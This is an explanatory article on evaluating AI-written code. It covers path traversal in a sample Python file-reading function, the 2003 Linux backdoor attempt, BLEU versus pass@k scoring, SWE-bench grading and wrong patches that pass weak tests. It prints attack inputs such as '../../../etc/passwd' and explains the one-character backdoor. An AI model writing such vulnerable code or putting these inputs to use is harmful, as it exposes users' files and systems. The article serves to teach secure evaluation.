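# Evaluating AI-generated code for errors and hazards, and why methods made for text do not suffice

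## How generated code differs from generated prose

Evaluating generated code means checking whether a program written by a language model does its job and whether running it could do damage. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce programs as text, much as they produce essays. A computer then runs the program, often before anyone has read it, so a mistake can affect machines and data. Checks that work well enough on essays can miss such mistakes.

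### Basic terms

A *program* is a set of instructions in a programming language. Most programs consist of many *functions*, named pieces that each take an input and return a result. The *specification* states what the program should do, in plain language or in formal logic. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains testing with a small function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function's specification is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400.

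A *functional test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the program checks whether a year is a leap year, the expected result for 1900 is "no". A version that only checks for divisibility by 4 gets 2023 and 2024 right but 1900 wrong, so testers will miss the error unless they try a year like 1900. A program is *correct* only if it does what the specification requires on every permitted input.

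Whatever decides that "no" is the right answer for 1900 is called the *test oracle*. It can be an assertion, meaning a condition that the output must meet, a reference program that ought to give the same answer, or a person. Some oracles are weak. Mughal and Bilal mention the assertion that any year reported as a leap year must divide by 4, which the sloppy function would satisfy even on 1900. A full oracle is easy to get for leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance and working them out by hand is laborious. This is called the *oracle problem*. People can also disagree about the right output. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one true oracle, since one engineer's may differ from another's.

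Security has two terms of its own, *weakness* and *vulnerability*. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software that could, in some circumstances, give rise to a vulnerability. It introduces the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers each type of weakness. CWE-798, for instance, is a password or key written directly into the source code. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular program that an attacker can exploit. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the American standards institute NIST, collects more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger by accident. A password in the source of a script that never leaves one locked laptop is a weakness, but the same line in the software of a router on public sale is a vulnerability.

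### A reader who repairs, a machine that does not

Evaluators of prose mostly check whether it reads well, whether its claims are true and whether it could hurt someone. Prose usually fails by misleading a reader. A program can contain no false or offensive sentence and still fail at either of the two goals that *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) separates. The first, functional correctness, means that the program turns inputs into the intended outputs. The second, security correctness, means that it keeps data and systems confidential, intact and available during an attack.

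Source code has two audiences: people, who must understand it, and computers, which must execute it (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*). Someone reading an essay can skip over a misspelling or supply a missing word and still get the meaning, but a computer executes code exactly as written. Allamanis and colleagues give the example of swapping the inputs to a function. For instance, if a line meant to copy today's file over yesterday's backup has the two names swapped, it copies the backup over today's file.

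A single character can turn a harmless-looking line of code into a security hole. In November 2003, someone apparently broke into a server that held a copy of the source code of the Linux operating system and added two lines. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (Freedom to Tinker, 2013) recounts that even an expert reading casually would have taken them for harmless error checking. Near the end of the first line was `= 0`, where a check would have `== 0`. In the language C, the double sign compares two values and the single sign assigns one. The line therefore made the current user number 0, the administrator with unlimited rights, whenever a program called the function in a certain forbidden way, instead of testing whether the user already was number 0. A developer caught the change because it had no record of approval, not because of how the lines read.

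Two programs with hardly any text in common can also behave identically. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. In one pair, both programs compute Fibonacci numbers, one with a function that calls itself and the other with a loop. In another, both count the 1s in a number's binary form, one by looping through the digits and the other with a single processor instruction. Such pairs are a problem for text-similarity scores, which evaluators of code adopted from machine translation. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley) collects several findings against these scores. There is no general method to replace them, because, as Li and colleagues note, no algorithm that always finishes can decide for every pair of programs whether the two are equivalent.

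### A function that returns uploaded files

An essay has to be right as it stands. A program has to hold up on inputs that its author never saw, and some of those come from people looking for a way in. Suppose that a user asks a model for a function that returns a file from a website's upload folder, given the file's name, and gets this in the language Python:

```python
import os

UPLOADS = "/srv/app/uploads"

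def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The function joins the folder's path to the requested name, opens the file at that path and returns its contents. For `report.pdf` it opens `/srv/app/uploads/report.pdf`, which is what the user wanted. But in a file path, two dots mean "the folder one level up". For `../../../etc/passwd` the joined path is `/srv/app/uploads/../../../etc/passwd`, so the operating system goes up three levels to the top of the disk and opens `/etc/passwd`, the list of the machine's user accounts. The name `../settings.env` might fetch the website's passwords. A name that begins with a slash can reach files outside the folder without dots, because Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part is a complete path.

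This weakness is CWE-22, path traversal. The first example in MITRE's catalogue entry, *CWE-22*, is nearly the same program, with a folder of user profiles instead of uploads. The weakness is old and common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth, and it has ten entries in a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

A sound repair works out which file the full path leads to, then checks that this file lies inside the upload folder. The more obvious repair, deleting `../` from the name, is easy to get wrong. MITRE shows a program that removes only the first occurrence, so an attacker can supply more. Deleting every occurrence in one pass also fails, because removing both instances of `../` from `.../...//` leaves `../`. All three repairs look about equally sensible to someone skimming the code.

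Functional tests written from the user's request would probably include a file that exists and perhaps one that does not, and `read_upload` would handle both correctly. Siddiq and colleagues describe this pattern. A functional error shows up as a failed test or a crash, while a vulnerability can go unnoticed until someone exploits it, often in a program that is otherwise valid and works as intended. Ordinary mistakes can also go unnoticed. Python will load a file containing a call to a function that does not exist, and the program stops only when it reaches that line, which might be in a branch that runs once a year.

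Meanwhile other people copy the code. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced a few lines of JavaScript, closely related to `read_upload`, that serve files from a folder over the web. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010, on a GitHub page for sharing snippets. In 2012 a commenter there pointed out that it was vulnerable. Others repeated the warning in 2014 and 2018, and each time somebody replied that the code was safe. The person who replied in 2014 had tested it. The snippet spread to Mozilla's developer documentation, programming courses and the question site Stack Overflow, where one page containing it had over 758,000 views.

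The testers were probably careful, but their own software removed the attack before sending it. Web browsers and the common command-line tool curl strip `../` from an address before they send the request. An attacker can use a tool that sends the address unchanged.

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the flawed pattern and broke into their own running copies of 1,756 projects. The median severity was 9.1 on a ten-point scale, and of 464 projects that received a full report, 63 fixed the flaw. The team also asked several chatbots for a simple file server, 80 times in total, and could exploit 76 of the answers. That number fell to 42 when they asked the chatbots to make the code secure, and to 56 when they asked for a secure server from the start. GPT-3.5 was among the models, so these error rates are out of date, but the findings still show how a flaw can spread from one person's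 snippet to thousands of programs and then into code that models write. False statements in prose also spread by copying, but a reader still has to believe each one, whereas a single working attack succeeds against every copy of the same flawed function.

### What three checks made for text would find

Suppose the model generates `read_upload` and explains that the function joins the upload folder to the requested name with `os.path.join`, opens the file in binary mode and returns its contents. This output would pass a fluency check, because the explanation is clear and grammatical and the code is tidy, with sensible names. The code also looks familiar, since thousands of programmers have written something like it.

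A factuality check would examine the explanation more closely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model breaks each sentence into small, self-contained claims, a search component looks for evidence on each claim in Wikipedia or on the web, and a verifier labels the claim "supported" or "not supported". The explanation yields perhaps three claims, about what `os.path.join` does, what binary mode is and what reading a file returns. Python's documentation supports all of them. The check would miss the problem with `../` because the explanation doesn't mention it, and the procedure only tests claims that the text makes.

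The function itself would probably never reach the verifier, because it consists of instructions. The first stage of *MAD-Fact* (2025), another such system, keeps only claims that one can check against facts and filters out instructions, suggestions and opinions. A bolder explanation might include the false claim that nobody can use the function to reach files outside the folder. A web search would find no evidence for that claim, since the function has only just been written, so the verifier would mark it "not supported", as it would a true claim about the same function.

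The remaining check, the harmful-content filter, should pass `read_upload`. OpenAI's guide to its moderation models lists thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None is specific to insecure code, because OpenAI built the filter for other dangers. The closest category, "illicit", covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as how to shoplift, and `read_upload` contains no advice. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 as a content safeguard for text and images, but lists protection against insecure code under a separate tool, LlamaFirewall. That tool includes a scanner which, according to Meta's *CodeShield*, searches generated code for more than 50 of the CWE weaknesses.

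### What makes code easier to judge

Code is easier to evaluate than prose in one respect, because evaluators can run it. A machine can run a function on thousands of inputs overnight, and pass@k, the standard score for code-writing models, is based on counting the programs that pass such tests. *NatGen* (2022) attributes this advantage to what it calls the formal channel of code, the exact meaning that compilers and interpreters act on, as opposed to the names and comments that help people. Because this meaning is exact, a tool can also search source code for dangerous patterns without running it, or completely rewrite a program without changing its behaviour.

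Some of these checks work without a written list of right answers. Mughal and Bilal describe differential testing, which runs two programs that should give the same results and treats any difference as a possible bug. One could run `read_upload` beside a version that refuses every path outside the folder, give both a long list of odd names, and look at each case where their results differ.

Path traversal flaws can be tested more directly. Akhoundali and colleagues put a file of random characters outside the folder that a server was sharing, then sent the server requests with `../` in various spellings. If the reply contained those characters, the server had exposed a file it should not have. Because the test requires no judgement, the team could report its 1,756 cases as free of false alarms. Factuality checking has no test this clear-cut, and researchers still dispute which sentences should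 be checked at all. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts that critics of SAFE, a well-known method, argued that its filter for irrelevant claims also removed many verifiable ones.

When generated server code is run, one reproduced leak proves that it is vulnerable, but a thousand requests that leak nothing do not prove that it is safe. The test also depends on someone thinking to try `../` in a request.

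### Recipes, dosages and contracts

One could object that the difference is only one of degree, since people act on prose too. A one-character error, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dosage, can kill. A contract clause has to cover situations its drafter never imagined, and the other side's lawyers will search it for gaps much as an attacker searches a program. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), which compares code with English, looked for kinds of English in which, as in code, misunderstanding has worse consequences than usual, and chose technical and imperative writing.

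Grimmelmann (2023), by contrast, argues in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* that what makes a program "bug free", or a computer "correctly functioning", depends on the conventions of a technical community. The meaning of code would then also be social, though conventional in a different way from the meaning of ordinary language.

Prose can also carry high stakes, and small slips in it can have large effects, so neither feature sets code apart. But a prescription normally passes through a person who may question it. Pharmacists query tenfold doses, though not always, and people die from the ones they miss. Cooks likewise ignore a misprint that calls for ten cups of salt. Contracts take effect through people who argue about what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* reports deep controversy over the right method and no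 consensus even on what legal interpretation is trying to find out. No person interprets the path that `read_upload` uses before it reaches the disk, and the operating system resolves `../` the same way every time, regardless of who sends it.

Machines can also act on prose, as when an AI agent follows plain-English instructions. But the agent has to interpret the instructions first, and it then acts on files and servers mostly by issuing commands, which are code.

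Grimmelmann's point holds best for the specification. Running a function cannot show whether it *ought* to refuse `../`. The same code might be fine in a private backup script that has to reach the whole disk, so somebody has to decide which case applies. Evaluating code is therefore never purely technical. Once people have agreed on what the program should do, however, they can find out what it does on a given input by running it, and the result does not depend on convention.

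Code does need its own evaluation, but in the narrower sense that evaluators have to look for the answer in a different place than they would for prose. To check a dose, a person compares the number with a reference work, and a factuality checker does roughly the same. No reference work records what `read_upload` returns for `../settings.env`, so someone has to run the function or analyse it as a program to find out.

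## Scoring code by running it

For years researchers scored generated code without running it, by comparing its text with a program that a person had written for the same task. Most used BLEU, a measure from 2002 that rates a machine translation by how many of its words and short phrases also occur in a human one. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) lists thirteen papers on code-generating models from 2016 to 2022, ten of which used BLEU. Comparing text takes little computing power and needs no tests. Ren, Guo and colleagues objected in *CodeBLEU* (2020) that running code requires a separate setup for each programming language, with its own compiler and enough computing power.

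### Two attempts at adding up a list

Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, and the human-written reference is this:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s
```

One model copies the reference exactly, except that its last line is `return x`. Given the list 1, 2, 3, its function returns 3 instead of 6, because `x` holds the last number in the list and not the sum. Another model uses Python's built-in `sum`, and its function is correct:

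```python
def total(xs):
    return sum(xs)
```

BLEU compares the tokens of two programs, meaning their names, symbols and numbers. It measures the share of the candidate's single tokens that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference. The broken copy matches on 18 of 19 single tokens, 17 of 18 pairs, 16 of 17 triples and 15 of 16 runs of four, so it scores 94 out of 100. The correct rewrite matches on 8 of 11, 5 of 10, 4 of 9 and 3 of 8, and the length penalty roughly halves its score, to 24.

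Ren and colleagues illustrated this problem with a function that should return the mean of some numbers but returns the wrong variable, and still gets a BLEU score of 95.47. They designed CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, as a weighted average of four parts. The first is BLEU. The second compares only single tokens and gives keywords such as `for` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The third compares the programs' grammatical structure, and the fourth compares their data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which.

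The data-flow part can catch `return x`, but it makes up only a quarter of the total under the equal weights that Ren and colleagues use in their worked examples. The broken copy would get a CodeBLEU score of 73 even with zero for data flow. The rewrite would get 66 even with full marks for structure and data flow, which it wouldn't get. The broken program therefore scores higher on both measures.

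Another of the paper's examples is a program that scores 69.73 even though it would not compile, because it lacks its closing brace and uses a variable before declaring it.

### Why researchers stopped comparing text

The best-known evidence against BLEU comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. They computed BLEU scores for many of Codex's programs. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

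Other studies found similar problems with text-based measures. In *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Bug Repair* (2021), changing how the code was represented to the model raised BLEU in one case but lowered the share of correct repairs. Evtikhiev and Sokolov asked software developers to grade generated programs from 0 to 4 and compared the grades with six text-based measures. On a set of Python one-liners, a difference of less than five points between two models' scores did not reliably show which model the developers would prefer, yet papers had claimed progress based on smaller differences. ChrF, a translation measure that compares runs of characters, matched the developers' grades best, while CodeBLEU did no better than general-purpose measures.

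Text comparison is easier to defend when scores are averaged. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between CodeBLEU and the rate at which programs passed their tests. But in the same study, the scores of correct and incorrect individual solutions overlapped considerably. CodeBLEU might therefore rank a set of models in roughly the right order and still be nearly useless for deciding whether to accept a particular program. According to *CodeScore* (2023), it also degrades towards plain BLEU on longer programs.

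Evtikhiev and Sokolov expected text-based scores to remain in use alongside tests, because someone has to build a careful set of tests for each kind of task. These scores are still used, but in a minor role. For example, *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) reports CodeBLEU but counts a translated program as a success only if it passes all its tests.

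### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen and colleagues proposed running the code instead, as a few researchers working on code translation had begun to do. They wrote a set of 164 Python problems called HumanEval. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, a short description of what the function should do, and a set of tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and GitHub already held solutions to many published problems.

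The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of passing in a single attempt when asked to add 1 to every number in a list. It had a 0.5% chance when given a function that scrambles text by rotating letters in groups of three and asked to write one that unscrambles it.

A program has to pass every test for its task. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced another early benchmark, also reported the average share of tests passed, since the models of the time rarely passed them all. Partial credit is hard to interpret, though. The broken `total` gives the right answer for any list with one number in it, so it would collect points for a job it cannot do. (If the only test were a one-number list, it would pass outright, and weak tests are a serious problem in practice.)

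Running unknown programs is also risky. Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment, a *sandbox*, to stop generated programs from altering the host machine or sending data over the network.

Models usually give a different answer each time, so one attempt per task is a noisy measure. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a task. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs and see whether any of them passes, but this gives only a yes or a no for each task, and the result can change a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs, n, counted the number c that passed, and calculated:

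pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of selections with no working program.

If a model writes n = 10 programs for a task and c = 3 of them pass, then for k = 1, seven of the ten possible choices fail, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and in 21 of them all five programs fail, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

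A simpler but biased method treats the five attempts as independent, each with a 30% chance of success, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average.

Averaging over tasks also hides how a model's failures are spread across them. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 0.50, and its pass@5 is the same because extra attempts never help. A model that gets five out of ten programs right on every task also has a pass@1 of 0.50, but its pass@5 is 0.996.

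### One suggestion or a hundred

A developer who asks for a function and uses the first answer should look at pass@1. In the example above, pass@5 is 0.92, but this developer still has a 70% chance of getting a program that fails.

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can find the program that works. Chen and colleagues measured how hard this is with Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. With one program per task, it solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With a hundred programs per task, at least one passed for 77.5% of the tasks, but they identified it using the benchmark's own tests, which a developer would not have. When they instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5% of the tasks, a gain of about 7 points out of a possible 40.

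A developer whose tests are reliable enough to select a correct program can get better results by generating many programs and keeping one that passes. A high pass@k is therefore meaningful for that developer.

Scores also depend on *temperature*, the setting that controls how much a model varies its answers. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because generating a hundred programs helps little if they are nearly identical. A high pass@100 may therefore come from a temperature poorly suited to generating a single suggestion.

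According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code models report k = 1, although the number of programs they generate to estimate it varies. StarCoder's developers generated 200 programs per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's interface.

The choice of k can also change which model ranks first. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes results on 60 tasks in the language Go. GLM-4.7 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 17.2% to 15.0% with one attempt per task, but Opus led by 25.0% to 23.3% with three. Neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better, because with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval for Opus's pass@1 runs from about 7% to 23%.

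### Grading a repair to a whole project

HumanEval's tasks are small and self-contained, but most programming consists of changing existing software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from such changes. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from twelve popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

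Suppose that `read_upload`, the function that returns uploaded files, belonged to such a project. A user files an issue: the function crashes when the requested file does not exist, and it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A developer fixes this and adds a test. As a SWE-bench task, it would work like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the whole repository, the project's collection of code, from just before the fix. It does not get the developer's fix, known as the *gold patch*, or the tests that came with it.
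2. The model writes a patch, which is a list of lines to change. The grading software applies the patch to the snapshot. If the patch does not fit the files, the attempt fails.
3. The software runs the *fail-to-pass* tests, which failed on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Here, the test would ask for a missing file and expect `None`.
4. It also runs *regression tests*, often called pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and have to keep passing. One of them might check that `report.pdf` still comes back intact.
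5. The issue counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass. The benchmark score is the percentage of issues resolved.

Both sets of tests are necessary. Without the regression tests, a model could resolve this issue by returning `None` for every file.

The real tasks are much bigger than this one. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, while the average gold patch changes 33 lines. Half of the tasks have 51 or more regression tests. The model may solve the problem differently from the original developer, as long as its solution passes the tests.

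In 2023 the best model tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the files. The model was given only the files that a keyword search selected. In almost half of the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed editing at one of the context sizes that Jimenez and colleagues tried.

Models now usually work inside a *scaffold*, software that lets them browse the repository, edit files and run commands, so a score is harder to attribute to the model alone. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with their tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some scaffolds also generate several patches and submit only one, so Brand and Denain recommend looking at pass@1 from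 a single run, which is closer to what a user gets.

### Scores in late 2026

Small coding tasks no longer separate the leading models. On SvelteBench, a minor benchmark for the web framework Svelte, 31 models have a pass@1 of 100%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest coding models of late 2026, is in 71st place with 93.3%, behind several older models from the same company. Rank near the top of such a table is a poor measure of ability.

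Scores on repository tasks have risen almost as far. The best-known version is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for OpenAI in 2024. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) found that the highest score on its public leaderboard was 76.8% in September 2025. Anthropic has since reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The rise from 1.96% is remarkable, even though the Verified tasks are a cleaner and therefore easier selection. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour.

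OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination as the reasons. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which uses the same kind of grading on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

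The companies now also report other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which some tasks have very exact specifications. One task is to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests use the original library as the test oracle, comparing its answers with the new version's, and then require the new version to be at least 5,000 times faster.

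Anthropic reported results on FrontierCode when it released Fable 5. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the field. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the newest version, in which the instructions are deliberately informal and the model has to work out much of what the user wants. More than twenty experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Their grading criteria cover both correctness and whether the code fits the project well enough for its maintainers to accept it. For instance, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the model may have to fix it in both places.

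Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%. In November, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

A FrontierCode score is a weighted total of many criteria, and a solution that misses an essential one gets zero. Some programs that score zero might well pass an ordinary set of tests. The 45.5% is therefore not the share of tasks solved, and it is not comparable to the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

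Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a resolution rate, similar to SWE-bench's, on code that companies had kept private. The tasks involve jobs such as billing, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best result in September 2026 was 38.8%, from Claude Fable 5.1. The models could not have seen this code or its solutions on the public internet, which is an advantage over SWE-bench. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so a model that went from always failing one to always solving it would gain ten percentage points.

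## Wrong programs that pass their tests

The leap-year function that lacks the century rule gets 1900 wrong, but it still passes if the tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A program that passes its tests is *plausible*, whether or not it is correct. When a wrong program passes, testers call it a *false acceptance*.

A correct program meets its specification, but a plausible one only has to pass the tests. If someone adds 1900 to the tests, the same function stops being plausible without any change to its code. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 39 studies and other sources, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that adding tests to a fixed set of programs can never increase the number that pass. More tests therefore bring "plausible" closer to "correct". But unless the tests include every permitted input, someone can always write a program that passes by looking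 up the expected answers and returns nonsense for all other inputs.

Testing every input is practical only for functions with few possible inputs. A function that takes one byte has 256. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to test them all. The function `total` adds up a list of any length, so there is no limit to the number of possible inputs.

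A program that passes its tests has given the expected results on the chosen inputs, on the machine where it ran. Wu and colleagues write that to conclude the program is correct, one must also know which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected results are right, and whether the program will run under the same conditions.

### What a hundred passing tests rule out

Suppose a function has a bug that shows up on 1 input in 1,000, and testers draw their inputs at random. The chance that a hundred tests all miss the bug is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a website called the function a million times a day, about a thousand of those calls would return wrong results.

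A thousand random tests would miss the bug 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that chance below 5%. By the same calculation, after n random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%, which is weak assurance for software that runs all day.

Programmers seldom choose tests at random, and this helps them a great deal. A leap-year function that omits the century rule is wrong in three years out of every 400. Tests of 100 random years would miss the mistake 47% of the time, while a single test of 1900 always catches it. But someone has to choose 1900, and a person or model that left the century rule out of the function may well leave it out of the tests too. Extra tests from the same author then add very little.

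### Lines that never run and results that nobody checks

Tests can miss a mistake because the faulty line never runs, which is a *coverage gap*, or because it runs and nothing checks the result properly, which is a *weak assertion*. This version of the leap-year function has a typing error in its third line, where the 4 should be 400:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return year % 4 == 0
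    return year % 4 == 0
```

With 2023 and 2024 as the only tests, the third line never runs. A coverage tool, which records the lines that a test run executes, would report this, and the tester could add a test for 1900. But if that test makes only the earlier weak assertion, that a leap year must divide by 4, the function still passes with its wrong answer, and the tool reports 100% coverage.

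A coverage tool can't help with the shorter version, which has no century rule. That version is a single line, which any test runs. Its mistake is a missing line, and the tool only checks whether existing lines ran.

Missing test inputs are the most common problem. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the gold patches (the human-written fixes) of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For 385 tasks (77%), they found at least one changed version that behaved differently but still passed every test. In 55 cases, replacing a condition with "false" switched off part of the fix, and no test failed.

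They then examined a sample of 77 of these tasks by hand. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15, the tests never ran one of the code paths that the fix had changed, and in 13 the assertions were too weak. In the other six, the tests lacked some condition in the surrounding environment. One of the weak assertions was in a test for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The fix was supposed to make Django's tool for splitting long lists into pages return page objects instead of plain lists, but the test converted each result to a plain list before comparing the contents, so a program that still returned plain lists would have passed.

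The 77% is the share of tasks whose tests a wrong program can pass. It doesn't measure how often models write such programs.

### An old problem in program repair

Researchers encountered false acceptances long before language models wrote code. *Automated program repair* tools try many changes to a buggy program until it passes its tests. According to Wu and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2015) reran archived repairs and found that some passed the tests but broke the program. In one experimental setup, the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, which was also used in judging its own tests.

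Smith and colleagues (2015) used one set of tests to guide automated program repair and a separate set to evaluate the results. The repairs often did better on the first set than on the second, a problem known as *overfitting*. Novice programmers' repairs overfitted too. In a later collection of repairs from a tool called PraPR, only 83 of the 1,988 that passed their tests were correct.

EvalPlus (2023) studied this problem in model-written code by giving HumanEval about 80 times more tests. Models and automatic mutation supplied new inputs, written conditions filtered out those the task did not permit, and a reference solution supplied the expected results. Pass rates on HumanEval and a similar benchmark fell by 15% to 20%, according to Li and colleagues. Even this many tests can miss rare bugs. If HumanEval's original 7.7 tests per problem were random, they would have a 99% chance of missing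 a bug that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs, and 80 times as many would still have a 54% chance.

Two studies then examined SWE-bench, the benchmark that grades a patch by running a project's own tests. PatchDiff covered 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 failed when all of the projects' available tests were run, and 260 behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one test generated to compare the two. The groups shared 45 patches, so each method found problems that the other missed.

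A patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong. PatchDiff's developers inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain, because an issue often doesn't specify which behaviour is right. If that sample is typical, about 8% of all 877 patches are clearly wrong, or 28% if every uncertain patch is also wrong.

The other study, UTBoost, found mistakes in the software that reads the test results. Fixing them changed the verdict on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, two overlapping subsets of the benchmark. For those patches, the benchmark had misreported the test results, which is a separate problem from weak tests. UTBoost also used a model to write extra tests, but these exposed wrong patches on only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks.

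### SWE-ABS: inventing wrong patches on purpose

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak spots in the tests before writing new ones. In the first stage, they had GPT-5 write more tests based on the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests. The model then reviewed the tests it had written and loosened any that depended on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.

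The next step was *program slicing*. The software started from the lines that the gold patch changed and traced which other lines supply values to them and which use their results. It stayed within the same function or class to keep the search manageable. A coverage tool showed which of these related lines no test had run, and the model wrote tests to reach them.

A test can run a line without checking its result, so the second stage used *mutants*, patches meant to be wrong. The model had to write mutants that changed the program's behaviour in a way connected to the issue but still passed the original tests. Three language models then voted on whether each mutant was relevant and whether it behaved differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant also passed the enlarged tests, the model wrote a new test that the gold patch passed and the mutant failed. If a mutant behaved exactly like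 the gold patch but failed a test, the model loosened that test.

One mutant came from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy reads a file format in which the word `NO` marks a missing value. To resolve the issue, it had to recognize the word in any mix of capital and small letters. The gold patch converts the word to capitals before comparing. The mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`. It passed because the existing tests used only `NO` and `no`.

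Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the thirty highest-ranked coding agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184, or 19.78%, failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the second-place agent moved up to first with 65.4%. The thirty agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

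The simplest step, a first batch of tests without slicing or mutants, produced most of the effect, exposing wrong patches on 190 tasks. Slicing and coverage raised the total to 198, and mutants raised it to 251. This fits what Li and colleagues found by hand, that tests more often lack the right input than fail to reach a line of code.

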